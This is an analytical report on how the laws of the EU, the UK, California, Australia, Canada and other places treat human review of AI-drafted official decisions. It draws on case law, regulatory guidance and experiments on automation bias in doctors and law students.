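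Holding a hearing is weaker evidence that a person made the decision than it looks, because the hearing only supplies material for the decision. Similarly, a clerk who typed income figures into SCHUFA's computer would not have made the score a human judgement. The important question is whether the referee's view of the testimony could still change the result after the draft arrived.

The agreement rate is also ambiguous for drafts in a way it was not for the bank. If referees sign 970 of every 1,000 draft refusals unchanged, they may have checked every finding and found those 970 drafts correct, or they may not have read the drafts at all. A better measure would be what referees did with drafts that later proved wrong, which requires the office to keep the drafts. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complied, so an agency that throws its drafts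 away makes its own defence harder.

The legal risk also depends on what the model produces. A draft with an outcome and reasons looks much like SCHUFA's score. A summary of the hearing gives the referee no outcome to follow, so a court would need evidence that a particular kind of summary reliably led to refusal before treating it the same way. An agency in Lyon whose referees almost never depart from the drafted outcome would therefore run a serious risk under Article 22. The risk would be much lower if the agency used the same model only to summarise.

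If the draft did count as an automated decision, a person's signature would not make it lawful. The agency would need one of the three exceptions: a contract, explicit consent, or an EU or national law that authorises the automated decision and protects the person's rights. A benefits office could realistically rely only on such a law.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour,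 reliability, health or similar traits. An AI model arguably profiles a worker when it drafts a finding that the worker's breach was wilful, but it does not when it counts the days before an appeal.

Parliament also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. Most automated decisions are now allowed, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. Disability and asylum files contain a lot of this data, so a department whose caseworkers merely sign drafts on those claims would need explicit consent or a legal basis backed by substantial public interest. If caseworkers did the same in an ordinary unemployment case, the decision would still be lawful, but the agency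 would have to offer the safeguards.

The Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on automation do not apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The warehouse referee would pass that test, because it requires only the opportunity, whether or not anyone uses it. For everyone else, involvement has to be meaningful, which implies that an unused power to say no is not enough.

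The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the fullest official reading in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. It says the person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have discretion and authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects this in every case, so checking an occasional sample does not make the unchecked decisions human. It also tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved.

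A referee could have signed the false sentence about the worker's acknowledgement after any of three kinds of review, and the criteria only partly distinguish between them. A referee who glanced at the outcome fails, because they did not take the relevant data into account. One who checked the draft against their memory of the hearing but missed the word "acknowledged" probably passes, as does one who accepted the false premise and reasoned correctly from it, because a person can be meaningfully involved and still make a mistake. The monthly target is more awkward for the agency, because it penalises referees for using the discretion that the ICO expects them to have.

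The training criterion fits language models poorly. Staff can learn which factors raise a credit score, but nobody can trace in the same way why a model chose one sentence over another. An agency could more plausibly train referees in the errors its tool tends to make, such as reporting an acknowledgement that nobody gave.

In the ICO's example of sufficient human involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager sees the underlying records, which are short and hard to misread. A referee who sees only a model's account of a fifty-minute hearing is in a worse position, and the guidance gives no example of that situation.

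One limit could matter for rule-based cases. The ICO thinks a system that merely applies a rule somebody has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision of its own. Read literally, this might put software that rejects every appeal filed after twenty days outside the safeguards altogether, even though the rejection ends the worker's case. But the ICO also lists refusal of a benefit among the decisions with legal effects, so an agency would be unwise to rely on the card example.

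The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this from human intervention, which is the right to have someone look at a solely automated decision afterwards. An appeals board's correction of the warehouse ruling therefore doesn't show that a person made the original one.

None of the five criteria is binding yet. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents them in a consultation draft dated 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned a final version for the summer and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. At the end of 2026,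 the Act's phrase "meaningful human involvement" is law, but the ICO's explanation of it is still a provisional opinion.

Organisations have a reason to read "meaningful involvement" generously, because if a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply and the claimant loses the specific right to contest the decision. The ICO saw this in recruitment, where it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many of them described their tools as supporting decisions, while the evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere.

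### California's three conditions

The California privacy regulator's rules cover technology that processes personal information to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". According to Rijo, the state approved the rules on 23 September 2025. The relevant duties, including notice before use and a right to opt out, apply from 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 businesses are still preparing for them.

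Human involvement requires three things of the reviewer. They must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision. And they must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The middle condition matters most. In a dismissal case, the recording of the hearing is plainly relevant information, so a referee who read only the draft would not have met the condition. The text does not define how much analysis is enough. It contains no minimum time and no requirement to write anything down, and a business could argue that a referee who skimmed the exhibits had reviewed them.

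The regulator's draft of November 2024 also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output is a key factor in the decision. Its example was a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor, which is close to the situation in SCHUFA. The final rules dropped this category. As a result, a bank in California is outside the rules if its employee really analyses the applicant's file and then follows a credit score, however much weight the score carries. In the EU, the score itself may count as the decision.

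The rules also leave out most of the offices this report has described. They bind businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, so public agencies are exempt, and they apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. A Californian could invoke the rules against an employer whose software made the decision to fire them, but not against the state agency that issued a model-drafted ruling on their unemployment claim.

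### Assigning the overseer under the EU AI Act

Under the tests so far, an organisation escapes the duties if a person really makes the decision. The duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 depend instead on the system's purpose, and careful human review does not normally remove them. The Act classes several uses as high-risk, including evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, assisting officials who examine asylum applications, and helping judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. If the warehouse office were in the EU, its drafting tool would probably fall under one of these uses.

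Article 14 requires the provider, the company that builds the system or puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

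Article 26 places the other half of the duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must also keep them for at least six months. Neither article places a duty on the referee personally.

Both articles concern whether people can override the system, not whether they do. A provider complies by making override possible, and a deployer complies by appointing somebody able to use it, so an office could meet the wording even if its referees approved every draft. The strongest argument against the fifteen-minute allowance would be that a referee who has no time to play the recording arguably lacks "necessary support". But the article does not mention time, and a deployer would reply that it is free to organise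 its own staff.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only performs a "preparatory task" before an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Summarising software may not qualify even if its vendor calls the task preparatory, because a summary that omits key testimony may well influence the outcome. In SCHUFA, the judges rejected the argument that a score was only a preparatory act, because accepting it would have let automated processing escape the rules.

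These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in *The National Law Review*, reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Until the duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR is the rule that an EU claimant can use against an automated decision.

### Refusals reserved for a clinician

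Some American states bar software from making certain decisions and name the profession that must make them. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, governs insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must first review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

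This law is more specific than the privacy rules about what the reviewer must read. It also lets an insurer use software to approve a claim, since approval neither denies nor delays care, but requires a clinician's involvement before a refusal. This is a sensible use of clinicians' limited time when a wrongful refusal can deprive a patient of treatment and a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. A benefits agency could adopt the same rule for its refusals, although taxpayers would pay for wrongful approvals.

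Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Because the review must be individual, the director cannot sign denials in batches, the practice at issue in lawsuits against insurers.

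Here too, the word "solely" limits what the law prohibits. A director who reads a model's recommendation, opens the patient's chart for a minute and agrees has not relied solely on the recommendation. It is harder to establish whether the director's judgement was independent, because the signature would be the same whether the director checked the chart thoroughly or only looked for support for the draft. Federal law governs health plans that employers fund themselves, so neither of these laws protects the many workers insured through such plans.

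### A letter that was not a decision

Under the laws above, weak human involvement counts against the organisation, but it worked in the organisation's favour in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 decision of the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and the tax office had the power to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. It asked him to pay about 839,000 Australian dollars by the end of January, a payout figure which it said included the interest charge. He paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed most of the interest. An officer had entered some details into a template, and the computer had generated the letter. The officer said he had never decided to cancel the interest.

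The judges held, by two to one, that there had been no decision to cancel it. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, relied on an earlier case for the view that a decision ordinarily requires both a conclusion that somebody reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed, so Mr Pintarich could not hold the tax office to that conclusion.

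Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of a decision had to change as machines took over more of the work, and he objected to letting officials disown a letter they had sent out in the form of a decision. People who receive an official letter cannot know what the officer was thinking. On his approach, the tax office would have been held to what its letter appeared to decide, as it would if an officer had written the wrong words by hand.

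Under the majority's approach, if a referee approved fifty model-written rulings with one click and formed no view about any of them, the odd result might be that there were no decisions at all. That might help a worker who had been wrongly refused, because the worker could say that the agency had yet to decide the claim. It would hurt a worker who had won, because the agency could withdraw the award by proving that its own referee had formed no view. A referee who glanced at the word "refuse" and agreed would have reached a conclusion, however hurriedly. The majority did not require a separate mental process for every sentence in the letter.

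Parliaments can remove the problem by statute. Australia's social security legislation, for example, lets the responsible official arrange for a computer program to make decisions and treats those decisions as the official's own. This gives the recipient a decision to rely on or appeal against, but attributes it to a person who may never have seen the case.

### What each test demands

The third column lists evidence that an organisation, or somebody challenging it, could realistically produce. Most of the laws do not prescribe this evidence.

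| Test and status in December 2026 | What the human must do | What evidence would prove it | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as read in SCHUFA (in force) | Have real influence on the result, so that the machine's output does not determine it | Saved drafts beside final rulings; how often reviewers changed drafts, especially wrong ones | The organisation controlling the data, including one that only supplies a score |
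| UK Articles 22A to 22D (in force; ICO criteria in draft) | Take a meaningful part in each decision before it takes effect | A record for each case of what the reviewer read and could change; training records; workload targets | The organisation controlling the data |
| California's automated decision-making rules (duties from 1 January 2027) | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Logs showing which other documents the reviewer opened; written authority; changed outcomes | The business using the technology |
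| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027) | Be able to understand, question, override and stop the system | Design documents, instructions and a test of the override function | The provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Oversee the system with competence, training, authority and support | Named overseers, their training, time allowed per case, system logs | The deployer |
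| California SB 1120 (in force) | Decide medical necessity after considering the provider's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances | The clinician's licence and notes on this patient; access logs for the medical file | The insurer |
| Arizona HB 2175 (in force) | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement | Time-stamped review of the single claim, with the director's own grounds | The insurer and its medical director |
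| *Pintarich*, majority view (Australian case law) | Reach a conclusion through a mental process, which the letter or ruling then expresses | The officer's testimony, or notes made at the time | Nobody has a duty to think; whoever relies on the decision risks losing it |

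## Whose reasons the law expects to find in the record

A decision can legally count as a person's and still fail because of the reasons written under it. Many legal systems require officials to give reasons when they decide something that affects a person's rights. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats this as part of the right to good administration. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who stops someone's welfare payments should state the reasons and indicate the evidence behind them. The judges and lawmakers who developed this duty assumed that whoever gave the reasons had also thought of them, or had asked a colleague to.

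### What written reasons are for

In a 1994 case about the rating of a dental institute's research, the English judge Stephen Sedley listed what reasons can do. Reasons can focus the decision-maker on the right questions and show the recipient that this happened. They can also show how the decision-maker reached the result and alert the recipient to a flaw that a court could correct.

A model-written statement can still help with the last of these. In the warehouse ruling, the sentence "The claimant acknowledged the policy" gives the worker something definite to deny, and the appeals board can check it against the recording, even if nobody at the agency ever believed it. A bare "claim refused" would give them much less to dispute or check.

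The other purposes depend on who wrote the text and when. Writing makes people think because a reason that seemed fine is often hard to put on paper, and a referee who starts with a finished draft never runs into that difficulty. The draft also can't show how the referee reached the result if the referee reached it by reading the draft.

Drafting by a model can also make careless rulings harder to catch on appeal. Appeal bodies often catch them by noticing what is missing. If a tired referee forgot to ask whether the worker knew the phone rule, the ruling might well contain no finding on knowledge, and the board would send it back. A model working from the agency's template writes a finding on every element, whether or not anybody considered it, so the board loses one of its better clues.

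American courts also follow *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which lets them uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. When a model drafts the ruling, the court is therefore limited to grounds that the model selected.

### The Morgan cases

In a long dispute over livestock fees, the US Supreme Court considered how much of the work an official must do in person. The Secretary of Agriculture had signed an order capping the rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents claimed that he had not heard or read any of the evidence or argument before signing, and had relied on what his staff told him.

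In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the court held that the Secretary of Agriculture would have acted unlawfully if, as alleged, he made findings without considering the evidence, because "the one who decides must hear". Chief Justice Hughes wrote that an examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, so the Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. But the official who made the findings had to "consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them". So an agency could probably let a model sort the exhibits, as it lets a junior employee do, provided the official who decides then weighs the evidence.

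The case went back to the lower court and the Secretary testified. He had read parts of the huge record to get a general sense of it, taken the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed proposed findings with his officials. When the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1938, the judges struck down the order for a different reason. The department's prosecuting staff had prepared the findings, and the agents had never had a fair chance to see and answer the government's claims.

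By 1941 the dispute had led to a new order and another round of questioning, in which the agents' lawyers asked the Secretary how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to answer, because courts do not question judges about how they reached their judgments and he thought administrators deserved the same respect.

The 1936 ruling creates a duty, and the 1941 ruling removes the most direct way of finding out whether the official performed it. This limit is sensible because, without it, losing parties would always ask to cross-examine officials about their decisions, and officials would spend their time in court.

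American courts treat borrowed text similarly. Trial judges have long asked the winning side's lawyers to draft findings and then signed them. In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas* (1964), the Supreme Court disapproved of a judge who had done this mechanically. It still accepted that the findings, though "not the product of the workings of the district judge's mind", were "formally his" and would stand if the evidence supported them. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled similarly in *Cojocaru* (2013), a medical negligence case in which the trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs from one side's submissions. It held that copying alone was not enough to set the judgment aside. The challenger had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not dealt with the issues independently.

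The same presumption would probably apply to a referee who adopts a model's draft. The signed ruling would count as the referee's reasoning unless someone proved otherwise, and the ruling itself rarely contains such proof.

There are exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court said that a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" could justify questioning officials who had made formal findings. It added that where officials had made no findings at the time, questioning them might be the only effective way to review the decision. Drafting tools make missing findings rarer, because an agency that uses one will have findings to show. In 2019 the court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived, but it had emails and drafts showing how officials had come up with that reason, and the warehouse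 worker has no comparable evidence.

A worker's lawyer might do better to ask for evidence of what the referee did, such as whether the referee opened the recording, which bears directly on the 1936 duty to consider the evidence. The agency would probably reply that drafts and logs are part of its confidential deliberations, which American law often protects. It is an open question whether that protection covers text that no official wrote.

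### A summary between the caseworker and the interview

British lawyers have made a similar argument about two of the Home Office's asylum tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews, and Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions from the department's notes on conditions in other countries. Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, signed a joint legal opinion on both tools in February 2026. Open Rights Group published it in March as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The group campaigns against the tools and commissioned the opinion to help people challenge them. The opinion is therefore legal advice for one side, based on public information, and no court has ruled on it.

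The barristers begin with the point that both tools create new text. An index could tell the caseworker which paragraphs of the interview to read for mentions of torture, whereas a summary can be read in place of the interview. If the model leaves out a fact, the summary doesn't show that anything is missing, and the pilot version gave no references back to the transcript. In the Home Office's pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete.

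English public law requires a decision-maker to take every material consideration into account, and in asylum cases the courts expect the written reasons to show that the official properly considered every factor in the applicant's favour. The barristers argue that the caseworker must have considered a fact personally, even if a tool has already processed it. So if a summary omits an applicant's account of a second arrest and the caseworker relies on the summary, the refusal is open to challenge even if every sentence in it is true. If the summary gets the arrest wrong, the refusal may rest on a material error of fact, which is a separate ground for challenge.

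The barristers concede that a caseworker may use the summary as an aid if they also consider all of the original material. They also don't accuse caseworkers of handing over the decision, because as far as they can tell the tools only assist. Their case therefore depends on what caseworkers do in practice, which is hard to find out from a refusal letter for the same reason as in the Morgan cases.

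Another argument avoids that difficulty because it concerns the department. Under a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, a public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts. The barristers think this duty is heavier where a mistake could return someone to persecution. They would expect the Home Office to measure how often both tools produce errors, whether they make decisions worse or treat groups differently, and whether a simpler method would save as much time, and then to keep monitoring. They also think that letting inaccurate summaries into decisions without safeguards would probably breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids sending people to face torture and requires a rigorous assessment first.

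They argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims, to know how, and to receive the summary. The applicant was at the interview and is well placed to notice a mistake in an account of it. They compare the position to *Eisai* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal held that the body which assesses medicines for the National Health Service had acted unfairly by giving a drug company only a read-only version of its economic model. One objection is that caseworkers have always made private notes, and nobody thinks applicants are entitled to those. But a caseworker's note records what that caseworker understood, whereas a summary may contain a mistake that no official has made or noticed. The objection is therefore much weaker when the caseworker has not read the whole transcript.

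The last argument is that an interview summary is personal data, so under data protection law applicants ordinarily have rights to see it and to have errors corrected. The barristers say there "will be a breach" if the tool produces inaccurate summaries. That seems too strong, because the accuracy principle in the UK GDPR requires every reasonable step to correct errors, and an isolated mistake need not breach it. An exemption also covers cases where these rights would prejudice immigration control. The barristers cannot see how it would apply, but the Home Office might. The right to correction is still the most practical of their proposals, because an applicant could use it before the refusal is written.

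### The government's answers

Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The barristers concede that the argument about relevant considerations largely fails if caseworkers follow this rule. But they had already doubted that caseworkers would, because the tools are meant to save time and a caseworker who checks the full transcript against each summary saves little.

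In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* claimed that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the source material. This claim and the minister's statement could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a duty to read the transcript is not the same as a duty to compare it with the summary. A caseworker who has already read a clear summary may read the transcript looking for the same story.

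Norris told Parliament on 27 April that the department gives claimants no details of its process or tools and that this had not changed with AI, but did not defend the practice. In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that claimants were still not told.

The two sides also disagree about the government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, which tells departments to keep people in meaningful control. Norris said that the department follows government guidance for all AI development but that the asylum pilots predated the Playbook. Open Rights Group presented this as an admission that the department had not followed the Playbook, but he did not go that far. The group's stronger argument is that the Playbook was in force well before the department rolled out either tool to all its caseworkers. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole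 binds the Home Office, though they expect judges to refer to it when deciding what is reasonable and fair.

A Home Office spokesperson, quoted in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, responded to the opinion by saying that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would. The department repeated this in October and said it would publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The barristers had asked what the trained officials would have read, and had not claimed that AI was deciding claims.

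More than one person can sign a decision that rests on a false reason. The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who had fled a violent husband with her child, and its letter cited a country policy note. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used "AI-hallucinated" evidence to deny asylum* reports that nobody could find the note, yet the judge who rejected her first appeal had also relied on it. This suggests that neither the official nor the judge had opened the note, though it does not establish whether an AI model invented it.

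### Explaining the machine's part

Unlike the Morgan cases, EU law gives claimants a right to ask about the machine. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that assessment, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

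The CJEU held that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision is a right to an explanation. The agency had to describe, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

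The judges linked the explanation to the right to contest an automated decision, since a person can hardly dispute a result without knowing what produced it. This is close to Sedley's point about alerting the recipient to a flaw. But the explanation describes the system, and no person needs to have held the reasons it contains.

Applying this to a drafted ruling raises two difficulties. First, the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the worker would have to show, along the lines of the SCHUFA judgment, that the draft had in effect settled the case. Second, the kind of explanation the judges had in mind suits a score better than a text. An agency can recalculate a credit score with a higher income and report the change. It can also rerun a language model with altered testimony, but the model may word its findings differently even when nothing is altered, so a single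 comparison would prove little.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, whether or not a human signed them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and EU or national law may restrict it.

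A worker in Lyon could use Article 86 to learn that a model had drafted the ruling. The agency might still answer in one sentence that a system prepared a draft and the referee reviewed it. The article does not expressly require the agency to disclose the draft or the referee's changes. Since the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to these uses until December 2027, it is doubtful whether anyone could rely on Article 86 before then.

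### Visa refusals in Canada

Canadian judges have faced the question of whose reasons a refusal contains, because the immigration department uses a spreadsheet-based program called Chinook to process large numbers of applications. Chinook displays applicants' details in rows and can help officers produce standard wording for refusals. It is far simpler than a language model, but it raises the same question.

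In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found that a visa officer had made it, although he accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. He thought the use of AI did not affect the court's task, which was to review the decision and the record for reasonableness. To hold otherwise, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance".

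Canadian courts look closely at written reasons. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to examine the reasoning as well as the outcome, and in *Patel* (2020) the Federal Court held that heavy caseloads do not excuse visa officers from responding to the evidence. An applicant therefore has a good chance of getting a boilerplate refusal set aside if it ignores their bank statements, whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

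This approach works well against bad text and spares applicants from having to prove how a department's software works. But language models are good at producing fluent, specific and responsive reasons, so as departments replace stock phrases with generated text, the test will catch fewer refusals that no officer thought about. Justice Brown could treat the process as secondary because the text of a refusal used to be reasonable evidence of the thought behind it.

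### Judges who sign text from a model

Official guidance to judges mostly answers the question of who owns the reasons by assigning responsibility. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name and does not generally require them to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. A judge may therefore use AI to summarise documents without telling the parties, but is responsible for the result.

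Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that the judiciary has trained immigration judges who hear asylum appeals to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. They may use it to summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues, put that list into a decision template and check a finished decision for omissions, but not for analysis. The courts service says the tool does not weigh evidence or arguments. Still, the list of issues determines what the judge weighs, and if the model misses an issue when it makes the list, it could miss it again when it checks the decision.

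Quebec's courts restrict AI at an earlier stage than the English guidance does. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that the province's courts adopted jointly after a newspaper found invented case law in a judgment. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written themselves, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility or draft reasons. Because judges must write the first version themselves, they have to think the decision through, something the English guidance leaves to each judge.

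Neither approach shows a losing party whether the judge complied. The 2026 rulings reached appeal courts because someone noticed mistakes in their text.

In Quebec, an arbitrator decided a healthcare contract dispute by relying on authorities that neither side had argued. The losing party found that every one was invented or misattributed. According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, Justice Sheehan of the Superior Court considered how serious the breach was, whether it had affected the integrity of the proceedings and how it had affected the award. The authorities were the only legal support for the arbitrator's reasoning. The judge concluded on the balance of the evidence that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the result", and annulled the award. He inferred from the text of the award that the arbitrator had not reviewed it, an inference that courts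 applying the Morgan presumption are reluctant to make.

A judge in Oristano, Italy, left part of a chatbot's reply in a civil judgment, including its offer to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling. UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI* reports that the appeal court did not regard such traces as proof that the judge had let the algorithm interpret the law, assess the evidence or decide. The losing company has appealed to Italy's Supreme Court. The leftover text shows that the judge did not proofread carefully, but it is also what one would expect from a judge who had already chosen the outcome and wanted help with the wording.

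American appeals judges responded more harshly to an order that a law clerk had drafted with AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that they vacated the resulting injunction and moved the case to another judge.

In South Africa, an acting judge's decision about where two separated parents should send their children to school contained at least 11 false or inaccurate citations. The father's lawyers argued that the judge could not have considered cases that did not exist, and asked for a fresh hearing. allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that the three appeal judges dismissed the appeal because they agreed with the outcome. In a separate judgment, Judge Opperman called AI the most plausible explanation for one of the invented cases but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She had chosen not to ask him, because she thought a private conversation between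 judges would hide the matter from the litigants. She referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, and left it to the council to ask how he had written the judgment.

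## Experiments on people who review machine drafts and recommendations

European and Californian rules on human involvement assume that a trained person with enough authority can find errors in a machine's output. Researchers can test this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and counting how often they notice. They ran such experiments with pilots and plant operators long before offices had language models.

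The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, as when a summary leaves out the worker's denial and the referee does not notice. They also act on incorrect advice, as when the referee signs a false finding. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or text on later judgement. It can affect even people who reject the machine's answer, because the answer they give instead may still lie closer to it than it would have otherwise.

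*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) discusses automation bias alongside the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people disregard advice that would have improved their decision. The same reviewer can do both, accepting a bad draft and then making a good one worse.

### Doctors and drafted replies

Doctors who use a model to answer patients' messages do something close to signing a drafted ruling, since they read the model's draft, edit it as they see fit and send it in their own names. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply, and four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the doctors on average failed to correct two thirds of the faulty replies. At least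 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty reply, and only one doctor addressed all four.

Of the 20 doctors, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 called them trustworthy and 15 thought them safe to use. They were practising professionals in their own field, so inexperience can't explain the result. But with so few doctors and only four errors to find, "two thirds" is a rough figure. The study also doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made if they had written every reply themselves.

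The mistakes were factual errors and harmful omissions in otherwise sensible text. "The claimant acknowledged the policy" is the same sort of mistake. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a reader can catch the error only by remembering or checking the testimony.

### Law students and a statutory checklist

A trial from July 2026 had a written test to apply but no drafted ruling, the reverse of what the doctors had. It concerned default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued never responds. In Los Angeles only 6 per cent of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so court staff have to check the paperwork of the companies that buy old debts and sue on them. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements.

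Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that in 10 per cent the court should have awarded less. They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model selects quotations and tables from the filings, and a program confirms that each one appears there. After this check, the model writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the passages. The program would have blocked an invented quotation attributed to the warehouse worker, but the model could still misdescribe a real one.

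The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with about 88 per cent for those without it, and spent 26 per cent less time on each requirement.

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of student error, letting a bad case through and objecting to a good one. Only five of the seven requirements had defects to find, and the published rates are enough to estimate counts for those five. Each group made 204 reviews.

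| Requirement | Real defects | Missed, working alone | Missed, with the assistant | False alarms, working alone | False alarms, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
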